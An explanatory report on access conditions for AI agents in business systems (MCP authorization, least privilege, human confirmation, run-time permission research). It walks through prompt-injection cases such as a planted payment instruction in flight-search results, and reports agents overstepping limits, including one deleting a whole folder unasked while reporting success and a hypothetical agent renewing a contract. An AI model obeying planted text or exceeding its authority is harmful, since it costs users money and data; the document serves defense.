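# Least privilege, human confirmation and proof of security as conditions for giving AI agents access to business systems

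## What an access condition is and why AI agents are given them

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, which are functions it can call to do things such as read a file, send an email or make a payment. Once a company connects an agent to its mail, customer records or bank account, the agent can make mistakes there, so someone may want to set access conditions first. An access condition is something that must be true, or that someone must show, before an agent can enter a system or stay in it. For example, the agent may be allowed to read invoices but not pay them, a manager may have to approve every refund above a certain amount, or the firm that sells the agent may have to provide an audit report or hold an insurance policy.

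Companies also set such conditions for employees, contractors and ordinary programs. Unlike an ordinary program, whose steps are written in advance, an agent works out its steps from a request in plain language, and anything it reads along the way can change them.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard. It is one kind of connector, meaning software that exposes a service's tools to an agent. The project behind the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July 2026.

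*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, gives the fullest count of agents' tools, with 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein collected 73,338 candidate servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and a registry called Smithery, used a language model to remove documentation and unrelated code, and kept 19,388 servers whose tools had clear descriptions. Some of the tools only read data or help with analysis. Others, which Stein calls action tools, change something outside the agent. Action tools made up 36% of the published total, but their share of usage rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months.

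"Usage" here means package downloads, which Stein could match to only 3,854 of the servers. A download records that a tool was installed, not that an agent called it, and Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. The count also misses every tool a company keeps to itself, and software development accounts for about 90% of the downloads, so it is weak evidence of how many agents can already move money. It does support the claim that usage has shifted from reading to acting. Stein attributes that shift mainly to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, which are the tools whose possible effects are hardest to list in advance.

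### How an agent reaches a business system

Suppose a user asks a desktop assistant to fetch the board's third-quarter slides from the company file store. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) traces this case through the July 2026 version of MCP. The assistant consists of a model and the software around it, which the standard calls the client. Because the assistant has never contacted the file store before, its first request carries no credential. The store rejects the request and points the client to the authorization server, the system that grants access to the store. The user signs in there and consents, and the authorization server issues a token, a digital credential that software presents to prove that someone has granted it access. Each token has a scope, the list of things it allows its holder to do, which in this case might be limited to reading one collection of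 documents. If the assistant later tries to delete a file, the store rejects that request and identifies the missing scope, and the client has to request the additional access.

Once the client has the token, it requests a list of tools from the store's MCP server. The server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs, and the client passes these to the model. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, but this only produces structured text and has no effect outside the model. The client then sends that text to the server as a request, with the token attached. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next call.

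The model therefore only requests an action, and other software carries it out. Checks can be placed in the client, before the request goes out, and in the server, before the function runs. Under *Tools* (2026), the page of the Model Context Protocol specification that covers this exchange, servers must implement access controls and validate their inputs. Clients *should* ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, and there *should* always be a person who can deny a call. In technical standards "must" is binding and "should" is a recommendation, so a product can follow the standard and still let an agent run with nobody watching.

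Much of the security engineering in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) concerns tokens. Under its *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server must accept only tokens issued for it and must not pass a client's token on to another service. Authorization servers should also issue short-lived tokens, because a thief can use a stolen token to send requests that look legitimate to the service receiving them.

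An agent can take an action that nobody authorized even when its token is genuine and has not been stolen, the agent is the one the user signed up, and the scope covers the call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, separates authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether the particular action is allowed. A scope such as "email.send" permits the sending of email but does not specify the recipient, the content or the task. An agent that sends a sales report to the finance director, as its user asked, presents the same token with the same scope as an agent that sends the report to a stranger, so the mail service cannot distinguish the two requests from the token alone.

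Timing widens the gap. The user consents once, when the authorization server issues the token, and the agent may then act hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. Dissanayaka writes that the protocol can confirm that a grant is valid but "does not tell you the agent should have wanted it." Newer token formats can carry more detail about a single transaction, but Surapani and colleagues doubt that format is the real obstacle. A user who writes "triage these tickets" has stated a goal, and someone or something still has to turn it into a list of permitted operations that a server can enforce.

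### Least privilege and the confused deputy

One old answer is to grant less authority to begin with. Nobody knew how to build a system without flaws in 1975, so Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. One of them is least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper's first reason for it is that it limits the damage an accident or error can cause. Also, if someone misuses a privilege, investigators need to examine only the programs that held it. For an agent, least privilege means granting only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them.

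Least privilege depends on two other principles in the list. The first is that access should start at nothing and grow by explicit permission, because a mistake then tends to lock someone out, which people notice quickly. The second is that the system should check every access to every object and be wary of relying on an earlier approval.

The hard part of applying least privilege to agents is knowing the smallest set of permissions they need. An Android app does a fixed range of jobs, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs and a reviewer can compare them with the code. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent has no fixed code to compare with. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs to open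 that issue and write in the comment box, and should have access to nothing else in the user's session. Nobody could have written that rule before the user typed the request, and the next request, to summarize the same issue, calls for a different rule. A company that fixes an agent's permissions once, in advance, will tend to grant more than any single task requires.

Even a program with well-chosen permissions can become a "confused deputy", which means it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The programmer Norm Hardy described an example in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). At Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, customers could run a compiler (a program that translates code) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers had given it the right to write to any file there, including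 the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had the right to write there and let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy attributes the fault to the fact that the compiler "serves two masters". It held authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to mark which it was using.

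Least privilege would have saved the bills if the engineers had let the compiler write only to the statistics file. But the customer could then have named the statistics file, which Hardy notes also needs protecting. Narrow permissions limit what a confused deputy can damage, but it can still be tricked into misusing the permissions it has. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a file and carry the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for one of the customer's own files, and the compiler would use it to write the output, keeping the customer's authority separate from its own.

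Prompt injection is text planted in something an agent reads that leads it to act against its user's wishes. The news site The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it for interview. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, describes such attacks as exploiting an "inherently confusable deputy", because a model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. An attacker with no access to a company's systems can therefore misuse the agent's access by planting text where the agent will read it.

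*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could cost money. A user asks an agent to plan a trip to Paris, and a compromised flight-search tool returns a result with an instruction in its notes field to authorize a $500 payment to the attacker. If the agent has a payment tool and a token that covers payments, every check on the token passes. The attack enters through the results of a tool the agent was supposed to use. Email has the same weakness, because an agent with permission to read an inbox will also read whatever strangers send to it.

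Training models to ignore planted instructions helps, but Christodorescu and colleagues give two reasons not to base an access decision on it. First, if a model correctly refuses 99% of the time, attackers can search systematically for the other 1%. Second, an agent cannot ignore every instruction it encounters, because it learns to use new tools by following their documentation. The NCSC, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, advises reducing both the risk and the impact instead of looking for a complete fix. A language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

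Governments have since made the same point about permissions. In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. According to TechInformed, the agencies list privilege among five areas of risk and warn that a single compromise can do more damage when an agent has too many permissions.

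### Conditions that limit and conditions that inform

Permissions and human confirmation limit what an agent can do while it works. A supplier produces a certificate, an audit report or an insurance policy beforehand, and the buyer reads it to decide whether to give the agent access. Much confusion in buying agents comes from treating one kind of condition as a substitute for the other.

A permission limits what an agent can do. If the receiving service checks every call, the limit holds whatever the model produces, including after a successful prompt injection. An instruction to the model, such as a line in its prompt forbidding payments, does not enforce a limit. Saltzer and Schroeder made this distinction in their own terms when they wrote that mechanisms that prevent mistakes but that a user can deliberately bypass are useful but have little value as protection. A permitted call may still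 be one the user did not want. Permissions can also combine to allow more than anyone meant to grant. Surapani and colleagues list among their threats an agent that combines a permitted tool for reading data with a permitted tool for sending it out.

Human confirmation is a rule that specified kinds of action take effect only after a person approves them. It covers part of what permissions miss, because the person can compare the proposed action with what they meant. The rule descends from another of the 1975 principles, that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one. If different people hold the keys, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. They cite bank deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons. Approval is useful only if the person sees and thinks about the real details of the action, such as the recipient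 and amount of a payment, and a record of the click can't establish that they did.

A supplier's certificate (for example, one for AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents) or audit report can establish that an assessor compared the supplier's controls with a stated list at a certain date. This helps a buyer who cannot inspect those controls directly, but it does not block any of the agent's calls. It also describes only the supplier's side, while the buyer usually decides how much of its own business the agent can reach, so a well-audited agent with an over-broad token remains dangerous. The evidence also becomes outdated. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments, although nobody has deployed new code. They argue that such changes should trigger a fresh approval.

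Insurance means that another company has agreed to pay for certain losses, up to a limit and on certain terms. It does not change the chance of a loss unless the insurer requires better controls as a condition of cover.

### Who sets the conditions

Four parties can set access conditions. The company that deploys the agent makes the most decisions. It picks the model and the tools, supplies the credentials and writes the policy, and it can forbid an action that one of its own users asks for. The AI platform, which provides the client and often a catalogue of connectors, decides how much of a proposed call the user sees and whether a confirmation prompt appears, since Model Context Protocol does not prescribe how that interaction is designed. The owner of the system being entered may be the deploying company itself, or it may be a bank, a shop or a software supplier that does not know the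 agent exists. The owner's server makes the last check and can refuse a call that has passed every earlier one. The insurer does not see calls but sets conditions through its contract, by asking for controls before it offers cover and by declining to pay for some kinds of loss.

The platform and the deploying company are close to the user's request, so they can judge whether an action fits it. The owner of the system being entered has the strongest control over what happens but often receives only a token. Surapani and colleagues note that the owner may trust the platform without knowing which person is behind the request.

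## Working out how much harm an agent could do

Access conditions take time and money to meet, and an agent that only searches a product manual needs few of them. Whoever sets the conditions therefore has to estimate how much harm the agent could do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leads, defines three measures. An agent's reachable surface is the set of records and systems open to it, what it can do there, and where it can send things. Its effective blast radius is the harm still possible with the security controls in force. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome it can cause before another independent decision is required.

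To work out how much harm an agent could do, a security lead first lists everything the agent can read, change and contact, including any credentials it could pick up on the way. The lead then marks the outcomes that would be irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to notice afterwards. For each one, the lead traces how untrusted text, such as an incoming email, could lead to it, and looks for a check on that path that works even if the agent is mistaken or manipulated. The maximum completed effect is the worst thing that can happen before such a check.

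Read access can also cause irreversible harm, because a customer record can't be made private again once a stranger has seen it. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies. If an employee has to approve each reply, the agent can't send a bad one on its own. But it has still read the sensitive records and could disclose them in another way that its permissions allow.

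The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, uses similar factors: the scope of the agent's actions, whether someone can reverse them, and how freely the agent chooses its own steps. IMDA also points out that an agent with control of a computer and browser can do anything a person could do with them. A list of that agent's tools would contain little more than clicking, typing and scrolling, so the inventory has to cover what every logged-in account on the machine can do. More companies will probably face this problem, because Stein found that such general-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads.

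An estimate of how much harm an agent could do should include harms that a sensible agent would avoid. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, describes two relevant failures. In one test, the instructions started with archiving a single file and ended with permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all without asking for confirmation and reported success. In another, a $5 million transfer failed only for lack of funds, which the study calls "accidental safety". An estimate shouldn't count that as a limit on harm either. These are selected cases, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often they do.

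Figures on typical use look more reassuring, but they can hide rare, serious harm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude, the company's own model, to classify 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard. That 0.8% is still about 8,000 calls, and one ruinous payment after a thousand harmless lookups would barely change the percentages. Claude also judged each call separately, so the study could not detect harm that builds up over several calls.

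### When every check passes

OpenAI's guide includes a hypothetical case in which an agent does harm without exceeding any technical limit. A company uses an agent to process invoices. The agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the invoice work can continue. If the vendor is on the approved list and the price is under the payment limit, every component permits the payment. But renewing the subscription means signing a contract, and nobody authorized the agent to do that.

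An employee would probably recognize that renewing a contract is a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional software would stop because renewal falls outside its rules. An agent may infer that renewal helps with its task and go ahead, using the same flexibility that makes it useful when an invoice is incomplete.

The list of an agent's possible effects has to use business terms as well as technical ones. If a payment by the agent could bind the company to a contract, the list should include "can commit the company to a contract" as well as "can call the payment service, up to $10,000." The payment amount is a poor guide to the harm, since a small first payment can start a long commitment.

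### Judging tools in combination

Two tools that are each fairly safe can be dangerous together, such as when one agent can both read confidential files and send email. OpenAI therefore recommends reviewing each capability "alone and in combination". It also warns about giving an agent both a command line and unrestricted internet access, because the agent can then get around more specific controls.

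*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against the best-known dangerous combination, which is giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Prompt injection can then lead the agent to collect the data and send it out. Even loading an image can leak data, because the image's web address can contain stolen text. Willison adds that MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources, so they can give an agent all three capabilities without noticing. A single connector can also provide all three. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes that exposed that code.

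Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a test. It has three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state, meaning alter something outside itself, or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the three. If a task needs all three, the agent should run only under supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

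Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's private mail to the attacker. The developer can block the attack by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders (removing A), running it in a test environment with no real data (removing B), or letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (removing C). Each fix takes away something the user wanted. An invoice agent is a hard case for the rule because its job requires all three properties: it must read documents from outside the company, see financial records and pay people.

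The rule assumes that an attacker who can get the agent to read their text can control it. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes strong evidence for that assumption. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most had shown near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

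Willison welcomed Meta's rule because the trifecta covers only stolen data, while "changing state" also covers deleting files or making payments. He later objected that Meta's diagram had marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent with no private data can still do harm, such as sending spam, if a stranger's text can make it act. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address agents' mistakes or excessive permissions, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege. The subscription case shows why the rule isn't enough on its own. An agent that reads invoices only from vetted senders has just B and C, so it passes the test but could still renew the contract.

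Combinations can also form across several agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the joint guidance that CISA and its partners released in May, describes a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. The company reviews those permissions only at deployment, and other agents come to trust the agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. If the company had assessed that tool only by its own function, it would have missed nearly all of this harm.

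*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to count such indirect reach. Suppose one agent can write to a queue that a second agent reads, or the two can exchange messages. If their permissions together span enough of the company, the first agent's reach includes everything the second can do. Parisel scores the span between two actions as F × 2^−(2D+1). D is the depth of the smallest branch of the company's organization tree that contains the resources both actions use, and F is a multiplier from 1 to 2 for sensitivity. In Parisel's invented company, a pair of sensitive resources in finance and engineering has a D of 1 and scores 1.75 × 1/8, about 0.22. A pair inside one finance unit has a D of 3 and scores about 0.014. The company chooses the score above which a link counts.

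The score measures how far authority extends, but not how harmful an action is. Reading a file and deleting it have a distance of zero because both concern the same resource. The method can therefore help a security team find overlooked links between agents, but the team still has to judge how severe each outcome would be.

### A worked example

Payments are a good place to try the procedure, partly because the harm can be measured in dollars. They are also a current concern, because Stein found that high-stakes financial occupations have disproportionately many action tools.

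Suppose an invoice agent handles 2,000 invoices a month and can make 50 payments an hour of up to $10,000 each. If it malfunctions or an attacker takes control of it, it could pay out 50 × $10,000 = $500,000 in an hour. Over 20 eight-hour working days, 2,000 invoices come to about 12 an hour, so the agent can make payments roughly four times as fast as it needs to.

A daily cap of $40,000 reduces the most that could be lost in a day to that amount, provided that the payment system enforces the cap and the agent cannot change it. Four payments of the maximum size would reach the cap. Legitimate payments also count towards it, so if 100 invoices a day average more than $400, some will have to wait or go to a person.

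A daily cap does not limit the total loss. If a $40,000 cap resets every night and nobody reviews the payments until the end of the month, the agent can lose $800,000 over 20 working days. That is the maximum completed effect, because no independent decision interrupts the losses. Having a person review the payments each day, with the power to stop the agent before the next day's payments begin, reduces the maximum to $40,000.

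The sum leaves out every harm that isn't an outgoing payment. The agent may disclose suppliers' bank details or confidential prices, which a payment cap does not prevent. It may sign a contract whose later costs fall outside the cap. If it can edit supplier records, it may replace a bank account number, and employees could then send payments to the wrong account. The sum may also overstate the loss, since a bank can sometimes recover a payment. It doesn't account for how likely any of these harms are, so it is useful for setting limits and comparing designs but not for predicting losses.

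### Matching conditions to access

No standard scale links estimates of harm to the conditions an agent must meet. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, describes a workshop of about 140 experts that produced seven suggested ways to classify agents' tools but did not settle on one. NIST did publish a simple grid with three levels of access (read-only, constrained writing and unrestricted writing) and two kinds of environment (trusted, and untrusted such as the open internet). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are more cautious and advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with letting an agent pay invoices.

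The table below sorts agents into tiers using NIST's distinction between reading and writing, and whether anyone can reverse the result. An agent belongs in the highest tier that its tools qualify for, alone or together. If it can read confidential records and open any web address, it belongs in the bottom row, even if it has no tool for editing or sending anything. An agent's tier can rise after approval, since a software update can add a write action to a read-only connector.

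| Access tier | Example for an invoice agent | Main harm to look for | Conditions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Looking up invoices and purchase orders | Disclosure of confidential records | Access only to the records the task needs; no open route for sending data out; a log of what the agent read |
| Reversible change | Labeling an invoice or preparing a draft payment | Errors that spread before anyone notices | The read conditions, plus limits on the type and number of changes, a tested way to restore earlier versions, and regular review |
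| Irreversible or external effect | Paying a supplier, renewing a contract or emailing an outsider | Lost money, unwanted legal commitments and leaked data | All the conditions above, plus caps that the receiving system enforces, human confirmation of unusual or large actions, a fast way to stop the agent and revoke its access, and evidence of the supplier's controls |

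## Limiting permissions to the task

Every tier in that table starts with access to only what the task needs. A company can narrow an agent's access at several points. It can hide tools from the model, hold a tool back until a step requires it, restrict the values the agent can use in a tool call, trim the data the tool returns, and limit what the agent passes to other agents.

### Where to cut

The coarsest way to limit an agent's permissions is to remove tools from the list the model sees. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give the example of an agent asked to summarize an email, which doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting mail. If those tools are listed while the agent reads a stranger's message, safety depends on the model refusing any harmful instructions in it. Removing the tools from the list, and having the software around the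 model reject calls to unlisted tools, prevents planted instructions from causing the agent to send, forward or delete mail.

Some tasks need a dangerous tool only briefly. An invoice agent, for example, doesn't need its payment tool until the last step, after it has read the supplier's attachment. Withholding the tool until then shortens the time in which planted text could make the agent misuse it.

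When an agent uses a tool, it fills in the tool's arguments, such as the payee and amount of a payment. Scopes don't restrict these values, a gap that *Beyond OAuth* (2026) traces to OAuth, the widely used standard for letting an application act on a user's account without learning the password. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common frameworks for building agents, found that they let a developer choose an agent's tools but do not, by default, authorize each call. A developer who adds a payment tool therefore has to write the check on payee and amount separately.

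Read access can be limited by the amount of data as well as the type. To check an invoice, for example, an agent needs the purchase order with the same number. If a search tool returns the supplier's whole file, including bank details and negotiated prices, all of that enters the model's context, and a later tool call could send it elsewhere. The server can prevent this by returning only certain fields and a limited number of records.

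An agent may also delegate part of its work to another agent, called a sub-agent. If the main agent can pay suppliers and the sub-agent inherits all its permissions, the sub-agent can pay them too, even if its only task is to tidy a spreadsheet. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding system that limits permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any project files or tool results, so text planted there can't raise the limit. Sub-agents receive permissions within that limit. However, the main agent proposes each sub-agent's permissions, so a manipulated agent could still ask for more than the subtask needs.

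### One payment, from request to expiry

OpenAI's guide describes how to match credentials to a task. Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to pay a paper supplier's $1,850 invoice.

The agent needs an identity separate from the clerk's. If it logged in as the clerk, it would have all of the clerk's access, and the payment log would not show which of them had acted. OpenAI bases an agent's identity on its software, the running copy doing the work, the task, and often the client and session.

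When the clerk makes a request, the company's identity system issues a token for that task. The token is bound to the clerk and to that running copy of the agent, and it can state the permitted purpose, here paying one invoice. To use the payment system, the software around the model must first exchange the token for a narrower credential that works for only one service and one action, and only for a short time. This exchange lets the company refuse a request before a usable credential exists. If planted text leads the agent to ask for payroll records, the identity system can refuse because the task does not cover payroll. The credentials stay in a separate store, outside the text the model reads, so the model can't leak them.

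The payment system itself then checks that the credential is valid, the supplier is on the approved list, and the amount is within the limit. OpenAI recommends placing such checks as close as possible to the effect they limit. A check in the agent's software is weaker because the agent may be able to reach the same service another way, for example through a browser.

A log entry then records who made the request, which agent acted, the task, the call and its destination, any approval, and the result. An investigator can use it to establish on whose authority the money moved. The short-lived credential expires, and any other temporary access ends when the task does. OpenAI recommends this design but gives no measurements of how much harm it prevents.

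If something goes wrong partway through a task, someone has to stop the agent and also revoke its tokens, because a token it has passed to another service may remain valid there after the agent stops. Revoking a token blocks new requests but doesn't halt a batch of payments already under way. Even if the system that issues credentials is shut down, existing credentials work until they expire or someone revokes them.

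Short expiry times limit the damage if nobody revokes a token in time. At the earlier example's rate of 50 payments an hour, someone with a five-minute token can make about four payments before it expires, while a 24-hour token allows 1,200 unless a cap applies.

Unused permissions are also a risk. *CreepScope* (2026), a study of the access agents keep after using it, distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from maintaining least privilege over time. An agent can pass every check and still have access to a contracts folder it finished using an hour ago.

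### Fixed roles and run-time permissions

Many companies give an agent a fixed role, as they would an employee. A fixed role is easy to review and doesn't change from one request to the next. The drawback, according to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, is that during every task the agent has access to every tool the role might need.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that fixed permissions can omit access that a chain of steps requires while granting unrelated access to sensitive data. The invoice agent, for example, might be able to read the whole supplier database but not the delivery note that would settle a dispute. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) adds that agents reach company systems through access controls designed for people and conventional services.

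Permissions set at run time can change with the task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that needs its email-sending tool to send Alice an update but not to summarize unread messages. If the tool stays available during the summarizing task, an attacker could use it to steal those messages.

Noyan proposes combining the two approaches. The role sets the maximum permissions, software that classifies the current task narrows them, and company policy prohibits certain combinations of tools. The classifier may misclassify a task and remove a tool the agent needs, or leave one it doesn't need, but it can't give the agent permissions beyond those the role allows.

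Run-time permissions require someone or something to turn a plain-language request into a list of permitted operations, the same problem described in the first section. Four research systems do this in different ways.

### How four run-time systems decide

Progent has a policy made of rules about tool names and arguments, and blocks any tool call that no rule allows. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The tasks turn out to be summarizing recent mail and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes new rules that let the agent read recent mail and post to Slack.

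A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old policy with the proposed one. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, while those that add permissions must be approved, either by a person or automatically under a setting chosen in advance. Later in the example, one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and a proposal to add such a rule would need approval.

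*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) works with the OAuth scopes that services already publish. The agent submits a plan of its intended calls. MiniScope calculates the least permissive set of scopes that covers them and asks the user for any that are missing. The user can grant a scope once, for the session or permanently, or refuse it. MiniScope then checks each call and withholds the real credentials from the agent.

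The calculation matters because the same call may be possible under several scopes. In Google Calendar this is true of 24 of the 37 methods, which are the individual operations the service offers. MiniScope minimizes

Σ cost(v) × x(v),

where x(v) is 1 if it grants scope v and 0 if it does not, and the cost is based on the number of methods that the scope opens. At least one granted scope must cover each planned call. Suppose a task needs two methods. One scope covers the first method and opens three in total, another covers the second and also opens three, and a third scope covers both and opens four. Picking the narrowest scope for each method separately would cost 3 + 3 = 6, while the single scope costs only 4, so MiniScope requests that one.

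Counting methods is a crude measure of danger, since a scope with two methods for deleting files scores lower than one with ten for reading public events. Zhu and colleagues let a company substitute its own scores. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) makes the deeper objection that they do not discuss whether the best answer is unique. An agent might be able to find a delivery date by reading either a mailbox or a contracts folder, and neither permission contains the other. Somebody has to decide which exposure is worse, because the principle of least privilege alone doesn't settle it.

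*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) limits which tools an agent can use at each step. Before deployment, it finds the agent's tools by analyzing the code and running the agent, and by default it labels any tool that makes lasting changes as high-risk. At each step, it checks the calls the agent proposes. If they are all low-risk, the agent keeps all its low-risk tools. If they are all high-risk, the agent gets only the tools it proposed to call. If they are mixed, the high-risk calls have to wait for a later step.

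A second language model then approves or rejects each high-risk call. It receives a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning, which shields it from some of the manipulation. But the summary draws partly on tool results, which an attacker may have written, so planted text could still influence the decision.

**Risk-aware causal gating**, Iyer and Babu's system, relies on a written contract for each tool. The contract states what the tool requires, what it produces, how risky it is, and which facts must be true before the system shows the tool to the model. For example, the tool for transferring funds stays hidden until the fact "payment confirmed" is true. Only trusted sources, such as a user's confirmation, may establish these facts, so the body of an email cannot make the tool visible.

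The system searches for the sequence of tools that completes the task with the lowest score. In the experiments, each step adds 1 point, and each tool adds a risk penalty of λ × 0, 1 or 4 points for low, medium or high risk. The company sets λ. At the recommended value of 2, one high-risk tool adds 8 points, so the system chooses a low-risk route instead if it is at most seven steps longer.

### What the tests found

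Progent and AgenTRIM both use the AgentDojo benchmark, in which agents do 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks in simulated accounts. Adding planted instructions to these tasks produces 629 attack cases. In the table, attack success is the share of attacks that achieve their aim, and useful work is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes.

| System | Test | Attack success | Useful work and other costs |
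|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, and ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios | AgentDojo: 1.0%, against 39.9% with no defense; ASB: 3.9%, against 70.3% | About the same as with no defense |
| MiniScope | Requests written by a language model for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack | None reported; the test covers permissions, delay and user effort | 1–7% more delay; a confirmation rate of 18–60% in simulated Gmail use |
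| AgenTRIM | AgentDojo | Lower than with AgentDojo's four built-in defenses | Higher than with no defense; about 1.85 times the delay and twice the cost |
| Risk-aware causal gating | RiskGate, a benchmark by the same researchers with 182 simulated tasks and 240 attack trials | 0%, against 100% with every tool visible | 100% at the recommended setting |

Shi and colleagues obtained Progent's impressive 1.0% attack success rate with the system set to accept every proposed expansion of permissions, to imitate a careless user. The result therefore doesn't test the approval step. It depended on the language model that writes the rules, which the benchmark's attacks rarely fooled. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, attack success fell to zero. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to read.

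Risk-aware causal gating let through no attacks, which follows almost directly from its design. The main test used a simple program that obeyed any planted instruction if the necessary tool was visible, and it couldn't call a hidden tool. Tests with seven commercial and open models also let through no attacks. An older method that ignores risk let through 25%, but that figure is the share of tasks (20 of 80) that Iyer and Babu built with a dangerous shortcut. Risk-aware causal gating also let through 25% when attackers could forge the authorization facts. Some of the benchmark's facts are also easy to establish. For example, reading an email is enough to set "deletion approved", though few companies would accept that as approval.

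Comparisons between systems are even less reliable. Betser and colleagues took the results for competing systems from those systems' own papers and concluded that Progent clearly reduces useful work. Shi and colleagues report in a May 2026 revision of their paper that it does not.

Studies also disagree about a much simpler defense, AgentDojo's tool filter, in which a language model picks the tools for a task before the agent starts. Shi and colleagues found that it reduced useful work. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the filter's results on 76 tasks and found useful work unchanged at 69.7%, with attack success at 6.5%. The 95% confidence interval for useful work ran from 59% to 80%, so a difference of a few points between two systems means little on a test of this size. The study's audit system let through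 2.0% of attacks, but it analyzed recorded runs, in which a blocked agent can't try another route, and the study does not claim that its system beats the filter. A company without the staff to build anything more elaborate could reasonably start with a tool filter.

Most of these numbers come from fixed attacks, but the researchers who broke 12 published defenses in October 2025 adapted their attacks to each one. Shi and colleagues tested Progent against an adaptive attack and report that it still substantially reduced the attack's success.

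Attack success rate also leaves out severity, so a defense that blocks most attacks may still let through the most damaging ones. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* scores each unauthorized action by how sensitive the resource is, what the action does to it, how far the damage spreads and what recovery costs. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, two agents with the same 20% attack success rate differed 89-fold on this score.

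### When agents pick stronger tools than they need

Run-time systems restrict the tools an agent can access, but the agent still chooses among those that remain. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do.

The researchers built 544 scenarios across eight fields, including business, healthcare and computer infrastructure. Each gave the agent a task and six tools, three ordinary and three with broader powers. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enroll a student in a biology course. The agent can go through the adviser, the registrar or the course system, or use broader tools such as an administrator's override that skips the enrollment rules.

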